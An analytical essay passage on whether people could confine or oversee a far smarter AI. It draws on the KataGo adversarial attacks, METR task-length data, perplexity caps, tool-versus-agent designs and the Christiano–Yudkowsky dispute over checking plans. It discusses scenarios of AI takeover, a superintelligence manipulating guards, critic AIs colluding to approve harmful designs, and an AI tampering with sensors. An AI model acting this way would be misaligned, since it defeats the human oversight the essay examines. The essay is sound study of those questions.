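KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacker is so bad at Go that human amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding the group. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts can learn the trick and win with it consistently without a computer's help, and it also works on other superhuman Go programs.

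Elo's formula can't describe a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo, because each of the three would need a higher rating than the next. A rating summarises results against the usual opponents, so it may not reflect a weakness that none of them has looked for. A very large gap in general skill therefore doesn't guarantee victory, even in a game where both sides can see everything.

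But the researchers had advantages that people facing a hostile AI might not have. They trained the attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, which they could query on any position as often as they liked. The attacker played far more practice games than a person could fit into a lifetime, and losing them had no consequences. A real opponent wouldn't willingly provide a copy of itself to practise on, or stay the same while someone searched for its weaknesses.

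An AI's developers have copies of it and better access than the Go researchers needed. They can run it millions of times and inspect its internal workings while it runs. But an AI that recognised a test might behave differently, whereas KataGo plays the same way in practice games as it does in a match. Training the next version could also remove a weakness the developers had found.

Attempts to repair KataGo are less encouraging for anyone designing barriers. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions trained against the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tried more thorough repairs, including repeated rounds of this training and a different type of neural network. Some repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every repaired version, usually with another variation on the ring.

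KataGo can serve as an example of a powerful system with a weakness for people who hope to defeat a superintelligence. But anyone planning to confine one would be in the position of KataGo's developers, defending a complicated system against an opponent searching for a single flaw, and the developers failed to fix a flaw they already knew about. Confinement is the more common plan, so on balance the Go studies support Yudkowsky's side, even though the stronger player lost.

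### Chaos and long-range plans

Neither game includes the weather, elections or eight billion other people. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that this makes chess a poor guide to the world. They accepted for the sake of argument that a future AI would far outperform everyone alive across many fields, but denied that it would therefore be much better at the long-range planning needed to take over the world.

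The argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. An engineer who designs a bridge has a short-term goal, because other people can judge the design before anyone builds it. The head of a company who chooses a strategy that might pay off in ten years has a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until it has been tried. Winning a game of chess counts as a short-term goal, however many moves ahead the players calculate.

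Barak and Edelman argued that an AI could take control only if someone built a powerful AI with long-term goals and such AIs were much more useful in several key areas than AIs with only short-term goals. Otherwise, people could use the short-term systems to defend themselves. The relevant contest is therefore between an AI with a long-term plan and people aided by short-term AIs that are excellent engineers, programmers and security experts.

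They doubted that the long-term AI would have a decisive advantage, because forecasts of complicated systems get less accurate the further ahead they reach. A supercomputer predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb does, but its lead shrinks over longer periods. Beyond some point, a typical figure for the time of year is as accurate as any forecast. If politics and business behave in the same way, extra intelligence helps a lot over days or months but little over decades.

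Barak and Edelman compared two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the directors could follow the reasoning and check whether the share rose. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that nobody could explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because the player has an answer to every possible reply. Barak and Edelman saw little evidence that such strategies work outside games, since one unexpected event can rule out the sequence of moves the plan depended on.

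Barak and Edelman also cited evidence from Sweden, where men take cognitive tests when they are assessed for military service and researchers have compared the scores of men in different occupations. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, but chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged only 0.85, and mayors 0.6. If fast, accurate thinking were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would have expected leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

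The same figures can be read the other way, because among chief executives, those with higher scores tended to run larger companies. Those at companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4, those with 25 to 249 scored 0.6, and those with 250 or more scored 0.85. Average pay rose across these groups from 675,000 to 1,926,000 kronor. Either way, we can't learn much about a mind far outside the human range from differences among Swedish men.

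### What an unpredictable world leaves open

Other writers had already argued that the limits of prediction would limit AI. Kaj Sotala answered them in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), six years before Barak and Edelman's essay. He agreed that prediction has limits, but pointed out that this doesn't mean people are close to them.

His best evidence came from a forecasting contest that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped organise. It asked ordinary volunteers questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a certain date. The contest scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. After a year the best volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which is about what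 you would get by always giving a probability of 81% to whatever happened.

The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead. They had no special expertise in most of the subjects, yet they did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. If differences between people can triple the useful range of a forecast, a superintelligence might extend it further. But the range may still be short compared with a plan lasting decades. An earlier study by Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than newspaper readers.

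Skill can also be useful where prediction is poor. Sotala cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who gave poker and warfare as examples of very uncertain activities that still reward good decisions. A strong poker player doesn't know the next card and will lose many hands, but usually ends a long evening with most of the money.

A planner can also revise the plan. Barak and Edelman's argument works best against a scheme that fixes every step in advance, and few successful people or companies operate that way. An AI that wanted power could take whatever opportunity came up and choose its next step after seeing the result. Each step would be a short-term task, and Barak and Edelman themselves expected AI to surpass people at hacking and at least some kinds of scientific discovery.

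One reader of their essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so they would have to show that none exists. This is partly fair, but the AI would also have to recognise that strategy among many others that looked just as promising, and in a chaotic setting it might have no way to tell them apart. Another reader denied that scientists have only short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew that it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed the proof.

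Barak and Edelman's proposed contest between AIs and people assisted by AIs has a worrying precedent, which they mention in a footnote. For some years, teams of a human and a chess program could beat the best programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended once programs improved again, presumably because the human no longer added anything. People might still be useful partners in a world less orderly than chess, but if they weren't, their defence would depend entirely on the AIs assisting them.

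Some parts of the essay's technical case for short-term AI have held up better than others. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding it for good results, and Barak and Edelman argued that the useful signal may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an AI completes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time and a thousand-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. In 2022 they described the method's success outside games and other simple settings as very limited, which is no longer true.

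Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is still harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research, which is roughly where Barak and Edelman expected difficulty.

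### The length of tasks AI can complete

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how far AIs' abilities extend. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AIs. If an AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, they say it has a 50% time horizon of one hour, however long the AI itself takes.

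The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the figure at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

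That projection assumes each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming this. Tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that took two minutes, but above thirty minutes difficulty rose steadily. A model could therefore extend its time horizon from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons was probably less impressive than it looked.

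Real jobs are also messier than tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or eighteen months at METR's rate. Naam argued that performance on real jobs will lag by longer than that because the gap is growing.

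METR's results also varied by type of work. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer than programming to the judgment a chief executive needs, so the results give some support to Barak and Edelman.

But a long task doesn't necessarily require an agent to predict far ahead. Someone can spend 27 hours fixing a program without facing an opponent or guessing next year's election result. METR's figures therefore show growing ability at what Barak and Edelman called short-term work, and leave their claim about long-range strategy largely untested. Short-term work may still be enough to cause trouble. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about cases in which its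 models had entered real outside systems during testing.

### Proposals to limit the gap

If the danger comes from a gap in ability, people could try to stop the gap from growing too large. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people.

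The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable, which recalls the friend of Vinge's who planned to keep up with the machines. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal didn't specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't.

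In the terms of the argument against plans to outwit, this proposal tries to prevent the AI from becoming far better than its designers at finding strategies. That would help even if nobody learned how to give an AI the right goals. It requires some way of measuring the gap, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from training it to predict a very large amount of text, so progress in prediction is the trend to watch.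 The figures he published were OpenAI's own.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined those figures for METR. They cover 13 models since 2022, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If perplexity is a good guide to ability, the period in which people could agree on a limit may be short.

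Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he released Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures. He thought the companies must not let AI build better AI without human oversight. But he doubted that perplexity would work as a limit. Companies measure it before reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so he argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that companies could game it and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

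Perplexity can miss differences in general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149, yet a perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that capability among downloadable models with the same perplexity still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models behave similarly, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a fixed limit on perplexity would at best cut the pace of progress by about half.

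Companies could also raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggested that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would assign low probability to every "zero" and "size" in ordinary text, so its perplexity would be high, but it could be just as good at breaking into a bank. They still thought a perplexity limit, alongside other measures, would be better than nothing.

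An Elo gap comes from games between two players, but even an honest perplexity score measures only how a model performs on its own. Language models already predict text much better than people do, so the scale has no useful human level to measure from. Control depends on how often an AI could get past a particular group of people with particular defences, which nobody can work out from a perplexity score.

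### A test with the odds varied

A more direct test would resemble odds chess. Researchers could set up a realistic organisation with its own staff, computers and money, and give an AI a goal that the staff would try to stop it from achieving. They would run the contest many times, for months at a time, using models of increasing ability. Then they would repeat it with more defenders, more time to approve each action or better AI assistants for the defenders, as Leela's developers varied the missing piece and the clock.

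Chess would be a fair guide to the world if each new generation of models won more often until they won nearly every time, and if extra help for the defenders delayed this by only a generation or so. Barak and Edelman would be right that the world limits what intelligence can achieve if the models' success levelled off well short of certainty and the defenders could push it back down with reasonable resources. The contests would have to last long enough for chance events to upset plans, because a weekend of hacking would test only the short-term skills that both sides of the debate already expect AI to have.

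A win for the defenders would be harder to interpret than a clear win for the models, because the models might not have been trying their hardest. Ordinary results also don't always reveal a decisive weakness. KataGo's didn't, and its weakness was found only when somebody trained a program to look for one. Researchers would also have to stop at the most capable model they were willing to test, so any conclusion about a much larger gap in ability would be an extrapolation.

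## Whether an unforeseen plan can be checked

In a contest between an AI and its guards, the AI carries out its own plans. People could instead build an AI that only describes its plans and leaves the decision to them. They wouldn't need to foresee a plan, because they could read it before anyone acted on it. Vingean unpredictability would then do much less harm, if people can tell a good plan from a bad one when they couldn't have thought of either.

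### An AI that only displays its plans

Holden Karnofsky made this proposal in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why he would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors. His example was Google Maps, which could already plan routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes on things such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

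Karnofsky called a program of this kind a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software. The program Watson acted as an agent when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its best answers with their scores.

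Karnofsky meant a tool like Google Maps, not a hostile AI in a box. Unlike the prisoner in Vinge's locked house, who wants to get out, Google Maps has no desires that would give it a reason to trick the driver. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

Yudkowsky replied within a few months that "show people the plan" sounds simple only in English. The full explanation for one of Deep Blue's pawn moves is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced program might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but nobody could tell from reading the sequence whether the protein would fold into the right shape. The program therefore has to select what to tell people, and that selection can go wrong even if the program isn't trying to deceive anyone.

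One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of a patient who asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die of it soon, and in despair he takes his own life. The reply gets a perfect score because it led to the disease being eliminated at no cost. Karnofsky's tool would avoid this if it scored only the actions it described and ignored the effect of describing them. But to explain a complicated plan clearly, a program has to work out what its reader will understand, so it is already choosing its words by their effect on the reader.

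Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might still be the best design, but he doubted that it was the natural one, because asking a person is often too slow. A car's stability control can't wait for the driver's approval, and a trading program places orders in microseconds. Companies now let AI agents write code for hours without asking anyone, so he seems to have been right about the direction of the industry. This doesn't make agents any safer, but it means people may have to give up speed and money to check plans first.

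### The dispute over checking and inventing

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. He argued that an AI worth consulting on a hard problem will consider options people don't, and that its output will take effect through a world people only partly understand. He concluded that people can't tell by inspecting the output whether its consequences will be good. Nobody could be sure of judging correctly even a plan from an equally clever person who was trying to fool them.

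This leaves room for plans simple enough to check, but Yudkowsky denied that any of them would be powerful enough to matter. He thought survival required a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He argued that if people could fully understand an AI's plan for such an act in advance, the AI must be weaker than they were at that kind of planning and couldn't produce a plan they needed.

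Paul Christiano answered two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because verification is "much, much easier than generation" in almost every field of research and development. He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He argued that AIs could reduce the danger by improving safety research or demonstrating the risks convincingly, and that no single contribution would have to save the world. People could then check many modest proposals instead of one enormous plan.

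People could also have AI help with checking a plan. Christiano suggested searching for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, since a person who would never have found a flaw may recognise it when somebody points it out. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently advanced AIs to make a deal in which the critic approves a harmful design in return for a share of the designer's gains. Christiano replied that developers needn't rely on the AIs' incentives, because they could keep selecting whichever critic was best at finding flaws. This works only as long as people can recognise a good objection.

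Christiano didn't believe people could check everything. In a footnote he listed difficulties he took seriously, including that an AI might tamper with sensors in a way people couldn't recognise even after examining the proposed action for a very long time, and that some bad actions cause no visible harm for many years. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that people can't check some plans, but disagreed about how much AI could accomplish using the ones they can.

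John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thought Christiano was badly wrong about this. In June 2024, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traced most of their disagreements to it. He expected that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, chair, refrigerator or water bottle, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know which features to examine, so manufacturers gain little by improving them. Someone whose screen is at a bad height, for example, adjusts without noticing and has a sore neck hours later.

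The two men had already argued about portable air conditioners with a single hose. The buyer can feel cold air coming out, but the machine also blows room air out through the hose, and warm air leaks in from outdoors to replace it. Wentworth expected safety research done by AIs to have similar flaws, which the people who asked for it wouldn't know to look for.

Several readers objected that he had changed the subject. They argued that it is much easier to find out whether a chair is comfortable than to build one, and that a hidden flaw in a food container counts against Christiano only if making a better container is easier than noticing the flaw. They were right about chairs, and people are generally better off buying furniture than making it. But a check can be easier than inventing the plan and still not be good enough for safety. If a plan would take a thousand years to invent and a hundred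 to check, checking is ten times easier but still too slow for anyone who has to decide this week.

In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth replied that one hard-to-check property is enough for his argument if people's survival depends on it, even if most properties are easy to check.

### What makes an answer easy to check

The belief that checking is easier than finding comes partly from computer science, where it has an exact meaning. Suppose you want two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. You could divide by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and you would succeed on the twenty-third attempt. If someone tells you the numbers are 83 and 97, you can check with one multiplication.

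The difference grows quickly. For a number with a hundred digits, this method could take nearly 10<sup>48</sup> divisions, while a computer would still check the answer almost instantly. Much better methods of finding factors exist, but they also slow down far more than multiplication as the numbers get longer. Computer scientists use the name NP for problems in which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, however long it might take to find one.

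Even a hostile superintelligence couldn't convince anyone who can multiply that wrong factors are right, because multiplying them checks everything you asked for. In this respect the check resembles a proof that holds against every strategy at once. Factoring also illustrates Christiano's hope for AI critics. You might struggle to tell whether 8,051 is prime, but if a critic suggests 83, you can settle the question with one division.

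A small change in the question can make the answer hard to check. Anyone can check that a list of moves solves a Rubik's Cube by making the moves, but checking that no shorter list would work is much harder. Mathematicians proved in 1995 that some starting positions need 20 moves, and a large computer search confirmed only in 2010 that none needs more.

According to an earlier essay that one of Wentworth's readers had quoted, checking a solution is easier than finding one for problems in NP, but these are by definition the problems whose solutions are easy to check. So they can't show that most problems have easily checked solutions. The discussion includes several problems whose solutions are hard to check. Nobody could write a computer test that identifies the best refrigerator for you by your own long-term values, because you don't know those values well enough to state them. If a hundred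 people each build one part of a machine and it fails, the person who made one connector may be unable to find out, even afterwards, whether that connector was at fault.

Even in software, stating exactly what you want can take as much work as writing the program. Programmers also use methods they understand when they write their own code, but checking somebody else's code means dealing with whatever methods that person chose.

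### Air conditioners in the eleventh century

Strong cognitive uncontainability means that people wouldn't recognise an agent's winning option even if they saw it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with people of the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They could understand a proposal to bring cold water from the river and run it over surfaces indoors. But if you showed them a drawing of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they wouldn't see why it was a good idea.

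An air conditioner lets a liquid evaporate inside the house, where it takes in heat. It then compresses the vapour, which makes it hot enough to release that heat outdoors. The design depends on facts about gases that nobody knew in the eleventh century, so a person of that time couldn't have checked it by studying the drawing carefully. *AGI Ruin* applies the same example to the human mind, which people also understand poorly. Optical illusions and hypnosis work on brains for reasons most of us couldn't have guessed. A superintelligence might therefore persuade a guard with words that look harmless to everyone who reads them beforehand.

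The air conditioner example is convincing about drawings, but it deliberately excludes the two easiest ways to check a machine. An explanation might teach people the facts they lack, and people given a working air conditioner would feel the cold air within minutes. Christiano's experience of research and development includes such trials. An engineer who can't follow the theory behind a new alloy can still test its strength by bending a piece until it breaks.

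A trial shows only what people think to measure, though, and only what happens while they are measuring. Around 1930 manufacturers began to fill refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons because earlier refrigerants were often poisonous or flammable and the new ones seemed harmless. The refrigerators worked well, but in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. People had time to discover and correct this mistake, but they wouldn't have that chance with a plan that can be carried out only once and can't be undone.

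### A proof that few experts expected

In 2026, AI produced an unusually clear example of an answer that experts hadn't foreseen but could still check. It concerned matrices, which are grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly. The ordinary way of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications, so doubling their size takes eight times as much work. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.371. It can't be less than 2, because the product contains *n*<sup>2</sup> numbers.

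Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), their opinions reflected a sense of how the world ought to be. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how AI settled the question. On 2 October OpenAI published a machine-generated argument that lowered the exponent to 9/4, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can do better. Even with the best method, doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.76, rather than the 4 that an exponent of 2 would give.

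Specialists understood the October result in less than a month, after failing for decades to find the idea behind it. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and three other mathematicians extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. By 27 October Amir Shpilka had written an account for other specialists, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

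The November proof is harder to follow. It is 111 pages long and shows indirectly that no better method of multiplication exists. If one did, someone could use it to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether the items in a list are all different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows.

People can know that the exponent is right without understanding this argument, because OpenAI also supplied a version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. They need to read only the statement that the computer checked, which Maier describes as short and readable. It lists the operations a program may use, counts each as one unit, and gives 9/4 as the lowest possible exponent. In Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), updated on 5 December, outsiders rebuilt the Lean version and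 ran it through two separate checking programs, both of which accepted it.

The formal check makes a practical difference. In October OpenAI withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry from the same collection after a sign error was found, and none of them had a Lean version.

But a proof checker checks only the statement that people give it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the November paper contained a second major result, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed. On the way to its conclusion, the model had proved that circuits for testing whether a list contains duplicates must grow faster than the list does. Nobody had proved a result of this kind before, and two outside mathematicians spotted it only after publication. Unlike this welcome surprise, an important consequence that people overlooked in a plan of action could do a great deal of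 damage, and the plan could still pass every test they thought to run.

### Judging safety research

Some AI safety research can also be checked, at least in part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, by retraining another model. Public tests already measured these failures, so each method could be judged by its score. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also carried over to a test the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

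The LessWrong writer frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can give such tasks even to AIs they don't trust, because anyone can measure the result. That is a little too generous, since a method might raise the score without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure, which is why Chen and colleagues needed the extra test. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are also hard to turn into a score, as frmsaul acknowledges.

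When a plan has no score, somebody has to judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of proposals and chose the better one in each. They discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the final set used only judgments they held with strong confidence. The best model agreed with them on 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would match about half, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance.

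The figure for people matters more here. Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels on only 77% of the pairs, even though the labellers had felt sure about them. The labels also show only which proposal experts preferred. Nobody carried out all the research to see which ideas worked, so an expert who disagreed might sometimes have been right. One reader objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time would probably help, but how much is unknown.

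How convincing a proposal looks is a poor sign of its quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals written by six AI models with papers that human researchers went on to publish. Experts who didn't know who had written which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The experts did notice the difference, but the result shows that current models produce good presentation more easily than good ideas.

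AI reviewers aren't yet a reliable substitute. In October 2026, Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reported that small changes in the task's setup can produce very different verdicts.

An imperfect reviewer works much better against honest mistakes than against an opponent. Suppose a reviewer approves every good plan and catches nine out of ten bad ones. If one plan in ten is bad, only about one approved plan in 91 will be. But a hostile planner who knew what the reviewer misses could make every approved plan a bad one. By contrast, multiplying 83 by 97 to check that they are factors of 8,051 works equally well whether the person who proposed them is honest or hostile.

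### Which plans have a reliable checker

A check is reliable in the sense that matters here if it rejects bad answers whoever supplies them, and does so before they can cause harm. To build one, people have to write down in advance everything they need the answer to satisfy. The further a task is from pure mathematics, the more they tend to leave out:

| Task | What people can check beforehand | What they may still miss |
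|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number | Whether the factors multiply to give it | Nothing they asked about |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Whether every step is valid | A formal statement that doesn't mean what they intended |
| Writing software | Whether it passes tests or meets a written specification | Security holes, and needs that nobody wrote down |
| Reducing deception in a model | Its scores on several tests | How a smarter model would behave |
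| Choosing safety research | Whether the reasoning convinces experts | Whether the research will work |
| Carrying out a plan in the world | Whether each step makes sense to them | Effects that depend on facts nobody knows |

Safety-critical plans mostly belong in the last three rows. People need to know whether a plan for controlling a superintelligence will hold when the AI is more capable than anything they have tested. Nobody can state this as a formula, and a trial that settled it might cause the disaster the plan is meant to prevent. The proof about matrices is excellent evidence that people can accept an answer they didn't foresee, but much weaker evidence that they could safely approve a plan of this kind.

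Engineers can reliably check some parts of such a plan. They can prove that a piece of code meets its specification, or test a machine in isolation. But the plan also depends on how the parts work together. If a hundred parts all have to work and each has a 99.9% chance of doing so, the plan will still fail about one time in ten.

Reviewers can also refuse any plan that contains a step they don't understand. An incomprehensible plan can't harm them if they never approve it, so the danger comes from plans they wrongly believe they understand. One of Wentworth's readers observed the same thing about code review. A good reviewer asks for a simpler version of anything confusing, so the bugs that get through tend to be the ones that looked fine.

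Under this rule, people in the eleventh century would have rejected the air conditioner and gone without its cooling. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about how much we would lose by a similar refusal today. If AIs can make the world safer through a long series of steps that people understand, reviewers can reject everything else without losing much. If only a pivotal act would be enough, a cautious reviewer would reject the one plan that could work. The rule also puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors approve plans they don't understand. In 1993, Vinge expected much the same pressure to defeat strict rules.

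## Whether the premise also counts against building in the right goals

People who can't check an AI's plans have to rely on its goals. Yudkowsky recommended this in 2001, preferring an AI that shares its designers' goals to one they have to restrain. But the premise that nobody can foresee what a much smarter agent will do might count against building a Friendly AI as well as against restraining a hostile one, since designers may have no way to know that a well-meaning agent will do good.

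### The prediction paradox

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum developed this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argue that to call an AI safe, designers have to predict that its behaviour will lead to an outcome they would accept, which might be as modest as "humanity survives". An AI gets harder to predict as it gets more intelligent, so safety is hardest to establish for the most intelligent systems, where it matters most.

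Their main argument concerns deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether an AI's decisions will be safe, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and would know the relevant result in advance.
3. So no such procedure exists.

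The first premise is too strong. Before considering any moves, a chess program that chooses only from a list of legal ones can be certain that it will play a legal move, even though it doesn't know which. An AI could likewise know that its decision will be safe if the way it decides guarantees this.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument allows merely probable predictions. A person can be fairly confident, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a serious difficulty with relying on such predictions. When human survival is at stake, a probable prediction needs a proven margin of error, and they know of no way to get one for a generally intelligent system.

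They also appeal to a theorem from control theory, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. They infer that anything able to control an AI would have to be about as complex as the AI, and perhaps as dangerous. But a model can leave out almost everything about the system, as a thermostat does when it controls a room with a metal strip that responds only to temperature.

### Kasparov as a partner

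The usual reply to the objection is that if you know an agent's goals, you can make some predictions without knowing its moves. Suppose Kasparov chooses every move for your side in a game of chess. You can't predict his moves any better than if he were your opponent, but the ones that surprise you now tend to help you. You would have to anticipate his moves to stop him, but to benefit from his help you only need to be right that he is skilled and wants your side to win.

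Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this reply fallacious because modern AIs have no goal that their designers wired in. They grant that if an AI did have such a goal, people who knew it could solve the prediction problem for that AI. The reply therefore depends on how people could find out an AI's goals. Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began with the easiest case, in which the designers write the goal down and the AI acts only on proofs.

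### Approving a successor without listing its actions

An AI that designs a smarter successor is in the same position as its own human designers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, thought people would probably build a superintelligence indirectly, by building an AI that went on to improve itself. The result would then depend on how well the first AI judged the later ones. They wrote that engineers might verify that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that it would be a different problem to verify an artificial general that runs an entire war and invents strategies nobody expected.

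The standard theory of rational choice doesn't solve this problem. An agent that maximises expected utility rates each option by the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. To rate building a successor, it would work out what the successor would do in each situation. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares objected that an agent able to do this in detail would already be as smart as its successor.

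Vingean reflection replaces the list of actions with one statement about all of them:

∀s ∀a: Takes(s, a) → Safe(s, a)

In words, for every situation s and every action a, if the successor takes a in s, then a is safe. The agent never has to specify a. Arbital states this as a rule: a successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every". Similarly, you can be sure that no even number above 2 is prime without listing the even numbers.

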